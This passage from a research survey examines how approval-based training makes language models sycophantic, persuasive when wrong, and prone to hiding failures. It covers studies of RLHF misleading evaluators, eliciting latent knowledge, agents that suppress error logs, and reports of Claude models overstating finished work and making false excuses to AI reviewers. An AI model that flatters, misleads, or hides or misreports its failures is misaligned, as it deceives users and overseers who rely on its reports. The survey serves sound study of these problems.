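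They then used best-of-*n* sampling to test whether these scores predicted the effect of optimization. A larger *n* produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fewer on prompts where it favored correction. This supports the theory's main prediction, since they had measured the reward gaps on answers from a different model. The theorems assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, which no real training run has.

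Direct evidence about raters is more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge how strongly each answer in three large sets of human preferences validated the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries.

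Much of this preference was reasonable, because raters often favored validation when the user was right. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less validating one. This difference fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, though the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

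Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI models could avoid the biases of human raters. Whether it does depends on what the rules reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

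The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 that emphasized the opposite values. Models trained for the prosocial values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

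### What it costs to remove the bias

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. When the user expresses a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with it. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) among the base model's agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average among its correcting ones. If *m*₁ is larger, the right penalty is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

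and otherwise no penalty is necessary. Of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model did, the result is the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the training taught.

In the worked example, λ is 1, which exactly cancels the extra reward for agreement.

| | Answers that agree with the false belief | Answers that evaluators accept |
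|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 69% |
| After optimization | 76% | 83% |
| After optimization with the penalty | 30% | 69% |

The penalty makes the trained model more honest with the user, but also lowers the acceptance rate back below the 80% threshold. If "aligned" means meeting that threshold, the model counts as misaligned once its sycophancy is fixed.

Shapira and colleagues derived the correction theoretically but did not test it in training. They point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. In practice, a developer would need to detect agreement and know which beliefs are false. Raters who share a false belief can't supply that knowledge, so it has to come from somewhere other than their approval. Training against the detector could also favor agreement too subtle for the detector to pick up.

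### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how this can happen in a widely used product. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' clicks, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the new mix of rewards would have made agreement covary more strongly with the total reward. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

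Before launch, the model did well on most offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the Model Spec discourages it, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the results of an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a few users with those of everyone else. The test measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

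The uneasy expert testers did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had only subjective impressions to weigh against the favorable numbers.

After the launch, the company spent two days monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and its staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. They changed its standing instructions that night, before starting the rollback.

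The relatively few users in the A/B test served as the evaluator, and their quick, favorable reactions certified the update. OpenAI's staff later caught the problem by comparing the model's behavior with what they had intended, helped by feedback from far more people who used the model over a few days.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users would have more time to notice flattery, but OpenAI would still be measuring their approval. OpenAI separately promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests looked good, so users' approval would no longer be enough to justify a launch.

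### What users approve of

OpenAI's accounts give no figures for how much users preferred the flattering model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and approval for the same set of assistants. They created three personas from GPT-5.4-mini using system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model. They told the "objective" persona to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy. The "soft-sycophantic" persona could disagree, but only gently. They also tested the model without any of these instructions as a baseline.

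In a test of accuracy under pressure, each assistant answered factual questions and a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. At the end, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in, not how much it knew.

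Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to the four assistants to discuss questions such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the hard-sycophantic one 4.47. They also rated the objective persona lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

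However, neither sycophantic persona's ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust differed significantly from the baseline's. This suggests that training on approval might do little to push an already agreeable model toward extreme sycophancy. It also means that people rated an assistant that was right 59.6% of the time under pressure about the same as one that was right 8.7% of the time, and gave lower ratings only to the most accurate assistant.

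The experiment shows which behavior users would have rewarded in those conversations, but not what training would produce, because the personas came from prompts. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. Because the prompts affected tone as well as agreement, people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself.

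Agreement can win approval even without a friendlier tone. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), 804 participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral one. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, and the style made no significant difference to those ratings.

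In another of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and reported being 13% more likely to return to it. But after the live conversations, those who had used the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair," so it seems they often didn't recognize the flattery they were rewarding.

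Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, without a neutral model. Their sycophantic chat model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Ordinary models may therefore already agree often enough to avoid losing approval by disagreeing, which may explain why Naveed and Fain found no further gain from exaggerated flattery. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where Reddit commenters had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases.

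### Asking for other people's acceptance

Advice also affects people other than the person who asks for it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps acceptance as the training target but counts these people's acceptance as well as the user's. For instance, if a user asks whether to have an AI write their reviews of conference papers, a copy of the model lists others with a stake, such as the papers' authors. It then simulates whether the user and each of these people would accept or veto each possible answer. Training favors answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

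This reduced the rate at which models endorsed the user from 34.4% to 3.4% on statements of intent to cause harm, and from 75.0% to 34.1% in disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person asking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also described the same dispute to the models from each party's point of view. The share of cases in which a model cleared both parties of blame fell from 62.9% to 26.6%.

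The method needed no stronger model and no new human ratings. The same model could judge its answers more critically when it considered people other than the user. An output-based definition would therefore give very different results depending on whether *E* is the user or everyone affected. But the wider panel is also a flawed evaluator. The simulated stakeholders have only the user's description of the conflict, so if it leaves out something important, they may all accept a bad answer. The training also sometimes led models to answer as if they were one of the stakeholders, describing their own hurt feelings. The researchers corrected this with another round of training.

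### Sycophancy from other stages of training

A reward that favors agreement can amplify sycophancy, but models may already be sycophantic before preference training. Developers usually pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Later, they train it on preferences using RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

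In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three families of open models after each stage of training. They measured whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In two of the three families, it made models less likely to abandon correct answers.

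These decreases are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that agreement will fall when the reward favors correction. They also show that preference training doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they used messages such as "Are you sure?" to challenge the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. It changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' test of the same kind of behavior, DPO raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used more elaborate objections, some with citations, which may be why the model often changed its answers even before preference training.

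Blank and colleagues' result is surprising because the preference data did not reward agreement. In about half of it, the preferred answers all came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model in the same family. The large model was 22.5 times more likely to give in to users, but the preferred answers in the data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. When one answer endorsed a false premise and the other didn't, the endorsing answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

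Even so, training on this part of the data produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. A model trained with the preferred and rejected answers swapped gave in 0.6% of the time. The first model had picked up a habit from the preferred answers' author, even though the examples didn't show it. Raters' taste for agreement can't explain this case, so checking preference data for flattery would not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

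Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer an explanation for some of the disagreement about where in training sycophancy begins. They tested 13 model versions from five families and separated two behaviors, one of which is deferring to a claim in the original question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model (one that has had only pretraining) already did this to some degree, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's.

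The other behavior is backing down in conversation after giving a correct answer. Most of the base models that could be tested held firm against a simple objection, but every model with further training backed down more often than its base model. This was already true after SFT. Preference training then reduced the behavior in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in OLMo 2. When the user's objection named a wrong answer, the models with further training switched to it in 61–100% of cases.

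Yao and colleagues also warn against measuring sycophancy by how often models change their answers. Further training made models more confident, so a user's claim could influence them just as much without changing their answer. The same confidence would make a wrong answer harder to correct.

In an earlier paper, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's wrong suggestion. Four of the five base models they tested changed a correct answer less than 4% as often as the versions trained to follow instructions. This does not fit easily with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models were often more likely than their successors to change an answer when the claim came with the question. Gupta and colleagues counted changed answers without dividing by the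 number of questions a model could answer, so part of the difference may come from base models having fewer correct answers to lose.

A model can also become more sycophantic after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question, as an assistant with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. It rose by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. A developer who certifies a model on questions without such profiles could miss sycophancy that appears when the model has information about its users.

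Preference training may have contributed indirectly even when a model is sycophantic before that stage. Yang and colleagues report that much of the SFT data for the models they studied came from other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training. Gupta and colleagues' one exception, a Qwen base model that gave in even more often than its successor, had some pretraining data written by earlier Qwen assistants. Neither group could test whether sycophancy had spread this way. If it does, a model could inherit ways of pleasing evaluators before any evaluator has rated its answers, and it might then reach an acceptance threshold with little preference training of its own.

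## Wrong answers that convince the evaluator

Agreeing with evaluators works best when they already have an opinion. When they don't, as with a long story they haven't read or a program they haven't run, a model can still get them to accept a wrong answer by making it convincing.

### A reporter that gives the evaluator's own answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the limiting case, where the evaluator cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can't follow its plans, so they judge each one by the system's prediction of what the vault's camera will show afterward. A plan that protects the diamond produces a reassuring video, but so does a plan that tampers with the camera. To predict the tampered video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the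 camera would no longer show what was in the room.

To address this, the developers add a component to the system, the reporter, that answers questions about what is happening in the vault. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. They hope it will become a "direct translator", which puts the system's own picture of events into human terms. But it could instead become a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

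| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the camera works in every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same scores. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Adding cases of successful tampering makes matters worse, because the evaluators will label them "yes" and training will then penalize the direct translator for correctly answering "no". More cameras and more attentive evaluators would make such cases rarer, but a system with sophisticated enough plans might defeat those too.

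If alignment is defined as the evaluator's acceptance, the human simulator is always at least as aligned as the direct translator, and it is more aligned when the evaluator is mistaken.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument. In one example, developers train a system to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels. The engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss the subtle bugs in some harder code. The system can therefore perform perfectly in training either by predicting whether code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two strategies give different answers only on the harder code.

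They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, then any system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a system, provided the training method doesn't favor some systems over others that score equally well.

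That second result establishes only a risk, because real training methods find some solutions more readily than others, which could favor either reporter. The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behavior, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach, training a model under oversight of varying quality and then, in use, drawing on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator. The model would still have to extrapolate to an evaluator better than any it had trained with.

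### The study by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues ran an influential experiment to test whether ordinary training pushes real models toward convincing wrong answers. Alongside their test with students and programs, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

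The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models. One was trained on about 8,500 earlier human judgments of answers and arguments on this task, and the other on about 39,000 general preferences from Chatbot Arena visitors.

To measure human approval, they hired 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The evaluators didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF. In all three settings, approval rose while correctness barely improved.

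| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

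A few gullible evaluators would not account for this either, because between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. A drop in effort would not explain it, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was more believable after training. In one case, the trained model supported its wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Before training, the model often undermined itself by starting to argue for one option and finishing with the other.

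The trained model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full suite, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, as a control. These models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, training had rewarded the right choice but not the argument for it, which left evaluators unsure. Under an output-based definition that relied on these evaluators, the model that had improved would therefore have earned little or no credit, and less than the models that had not improved.

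A probe that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance at finding the trained model's wrong programs, even though it detected deliberately planted bad behavior in another model almost perfectly. A developer who spot-checked the outputs might also miss the problem, because developers are human evaluators too.

### The re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll

The study's importance rested on its claim to have used a standard RLHF procedure, with nothing designed to make a model misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the code for the reading questions, hoping to build on the experiment, their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. The original model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before any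 reinforcement learning.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each story the model received to a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still settled the answer. For about 86–88% of the examples, it did not. To check GPT-4o's reliability, they confirmed that it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

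A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score only about 56 or 57%. The original model scored about 52% before RLHF and about 50% after it, which is the score expected from guessing between two options.

The reward models received even less information: the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

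Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in enough text. They also had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word. After these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Their plot of the training run shows a rise from 36% to 70%, so the size of the gain depends on the starting point, but it is large in both cases.

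To see how much the story mattered, they removed it and kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that most of the gain came from having the story. But even without the story, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Their conclusion that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern is therefore too strong, since the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove it. They did not test those two changes separately.

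Their test for trouble is also narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. A model whose arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat would pass, even though it was gaining approval without improving. Detecting that would require human evaluators, which Chandna and colleagues did not use. They also reran only one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model, because a single run took eight large processors about three days and their academic budget could not cover more.

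They inspected the programming code but did not retrain the model. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not expect these milder faults to explain most of the programming result. The students' verdicts are therefore the least damaged part of the original evidence.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They said that people with limited time can't check a long text against every answer, so a reward model without the story was meant to stand in for them, and that judges in earlier research didn't have the whole story either. They also said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentions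 the restrictions. This last charge is slightly unfair, because an appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the same table also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the trained model. Evaluators who can't check an answer are common, and they make the vault example difficult. But the system in that example has worked out the truth and could report it, whereas the question-answering model usually had no way to find the truth and had to choose an option anyway. The experiment therefore can't show that RLHF taught the model to misreport what it knew.

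The human results are still informative. After training, the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers, even though they had the stories in front of them. The model was trained to satisfy a reward model that could not check its arguments, and those arguments also persuaded people who could check them but had only three minutes. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that this experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary RLHF acts on that incentive.

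### When correctness pays

The dispute becomes easier to follow if one separates the ways in which a model can raise its acceptance rate *A*. Let *c* be the share of its answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Raising *c* by one percentage point raises *A* by *a* − *f* points, so the gain from being correct more often depends on how well the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. *A* also rises by 1 − *c* points for each point added to *f*, so making wrong answers more convincing increases *A* most when the model is often wrong.

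In the original reading experiment, the reward model had almost no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so *a* and *f* were nearly equal for equally plausible arguments, and correctness added almost nothing to the reward. The model could hardly have become more accurate anyway, because the truncated stories kept *c* close to one half. Making its arguments more plausible was the only improvement that was both possible and rewarded. When both models had the full story, the reward model could score right answers higher and the model being trained could find them.

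The programming experiment falls in between. The model was rewarded for writing programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests. Some of those programs were fully correct, but passing the remaining tests earned no extra reward.

As a model becomes more convincing during training, its incentive to become more accurate can also weaken. In the earlier invented example of a model that answers 100 questions, each additional right answer added an average of 0.45 acceptances before training (0.85 − 0.40) but only 0.15 afterward (0.90 − 0.75).

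What a model can easily improve matters as much as what is rewarded. If the model has the relevant text and is capable of answering the question, getting the answer right may be the easiest way to raise the reward, as it apparently was in the rerun.

Developers can try to help the evaluator. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Part of the gain came from correcting mistaken general beliefs, which about half of the judges had at the start. Weaker AI models got no comparable benefit as judges in most settings, and some became less accurate. This matters in practice because automated judges supply most of the reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work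 in which debate was the most successful of several oversight methods, but every method worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

### How persuasive models can be

A model can realistically make wrong answers convincing only if it is good at convincing people, and current models are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

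The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised donations by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

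The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI.

Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

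Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for politics, but less for training, because a rater who judges an answer within minutes rewards the persuasion before it wears off.

These experiments measure an ability that training for approval could draw on, but they don't show that such training does draw on it. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, and the participants were giving opinions on policy, with no passage to consult and no payment for being right. Someone checking an answer for errors may be harder to persuade.

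An earlier experiment resembles training more closely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, an AI system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. In leading commercial models, it increased persuasion by an average of 0.63 points.

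The reward was for changing minds rather than earning a rater's approval, and the loss of accuracy was modest. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, since a large Llama model made more false claims when the researchers told it to use fabricated information but was not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because the reward favored replies packed with claims, whether or not they were true.

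## Overstated success and unreported problems

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments could look at the whole program or passage, but much of an AI agent's work is often hidden from the people who judge it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. The evaluator may have only a log or summary that the agent itself produced, so the agent can get its work accepted by leaving its failures out of that record.

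Whether an agent scores higher by omitting a failure from its report depends on how often the grader would notice. Suppose an agent fails at one part of a task. A report that admits the failure gets 0.6 points. A report that omits it gets 1 point if the grader doesn't notice and 0 if it does. If the grader catches one omission in four, omitting the failure scores 0.75 points on average, so training will favor omission. Admitting the failure scores higher only if the grader catches more than 40% of omissions. Catching that many may be easy for a program with a thorough test suite and very hard for a research report.

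### What training learns from a partial record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let *s* be the full sequence of events and *G*(*s*) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only some observations *o*, such as a log, and forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*) about how likely each possible sequence *s*′ is. To the evaluator, the sequence therefore appears to be worth

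$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Standard RLHF treats evaluators' comparisons as if the evaluators had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it learns *G*-obs instead of *G*, then looks for the policy (how the agent chooses its actions) with the highest average *G*-obs. Lang and colleagues call that average *J*-obs, and the true average *J*.

For any sequence, the overestimation error is the amount by which *G*-obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*-obs, or zero. Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives the two definitions, both relative to a reference policy:

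- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher *J*-obs.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower *J*.

In the first case, the agent looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In the second, the evaluator underestimates it less, but the agent achieves less.

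Lang and colleagues prove that if training in their model prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best policy, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. *J*-obs minus *J* always equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The preferred policy has a higher *J*-obs and a lower *J* than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the preferred policy. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation on average, and each satisfies one of the definitions.

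Neither definition depends on the agent's intent, so a policy can be deceptive in this sense simply because training reinforced actions that gave evaluators too favorable an impression.

### Hiding errors in a terminal log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, which logs any error, or add a command that discards error messages.

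Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks the agent is as likely to have never tried to install it as to have failed and hidden the error.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average value | Apparent average value |
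|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A logged failure is worth −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values it at −2, the midpoint between stopping (1) and a hidden failure (−5). Training therefore rewards hiding errors, even though the evaluator would rather see them. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and half of the attempts fail, so it overestimates by an average of 1.5 per attempt.

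A more suspicious evaluator would fix this case. With these numbers, training switches to open logging once the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the agents' behavior changed exactly where the theory predicted.

But suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure will value stopping at −4.4 instead of its true value of 1. Trying CUDA with open logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so training reinforces the attempt. This is overjustification, even though the log is accurate, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

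### When an honest record is a waste

A second example shows the downside of reassurance more clearly. The agent has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal command logs only errors, so a successful installation does not appear in the log. A verbose command also records success, but it produces a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read.

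A quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, a success with the long log is worth 4 more, and a failure is worth 1 less. The installation again succeeds half the time. The value the evaluator assigns to silence depends on how likely they think it is that NumPy is installed.

| After installing Python, the agent | True value compared with stopping | Apparent value, if the evaluator gives silence a 10% chance of meaning success | Apparent value, at 90% |
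|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The quiet installation is best, but training would not select it at any level of trust. A quiet attempt produces no output if it succeeds and a visible error if it fails, whereas stopping never produces any output. Training therefore selects the long log when the evaluator's trust is below 30%, and above that it selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy and lets the evaluator assume that it did.

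The long log is accurate but wasteful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Their formal definition of overjustification is broader than this comparison suggests. It also covers an agent that stops when trust is 90%, because stopping removes the small risk that the evaluator undervalues a quiet success, even though the agent has justified nothing.

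Developers might do better by modeling what evaluators can see. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases where standard training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It did not stop the agent from hiding errors in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's comparisons can't fully reveal how they value each case. These tests also gave the training process the evaluator's exact beliefs, which developers would have to estimate for real people.

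Agents that write their own reports may be harder to deal with. In Lang and colleagues' model, what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the computer, not directly on what the agent says about it. They deliberately leave out the case of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports growth. The evaluator in the CUDA example can at least rely on the messages that appear in the log.

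### What users of recent agents report

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that models in ordinary use oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't (*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Redwood Research, April 2026). This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check.

The evidence comes mainly from Greenblatt's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and run further tests. The model often skipped substantial parts or did less than Greenblatt had requested, without reporting this. On large tasks, the final reports often contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with checkmarks, which implied that everything was done. The missing parts tended to be those where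 the model was most likely to fail and where failure was hardest to spot.

If Greenblatt then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically said at once that it had not. So it could identify the omission, though it may not have been considering it when it wrote the report. Models were less forthcoming with other AI systems. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they often called it a known limitation, said they had left it for the future, or claimed to have run out of time when there was no time limit. The reviewer often accepted these excuses.

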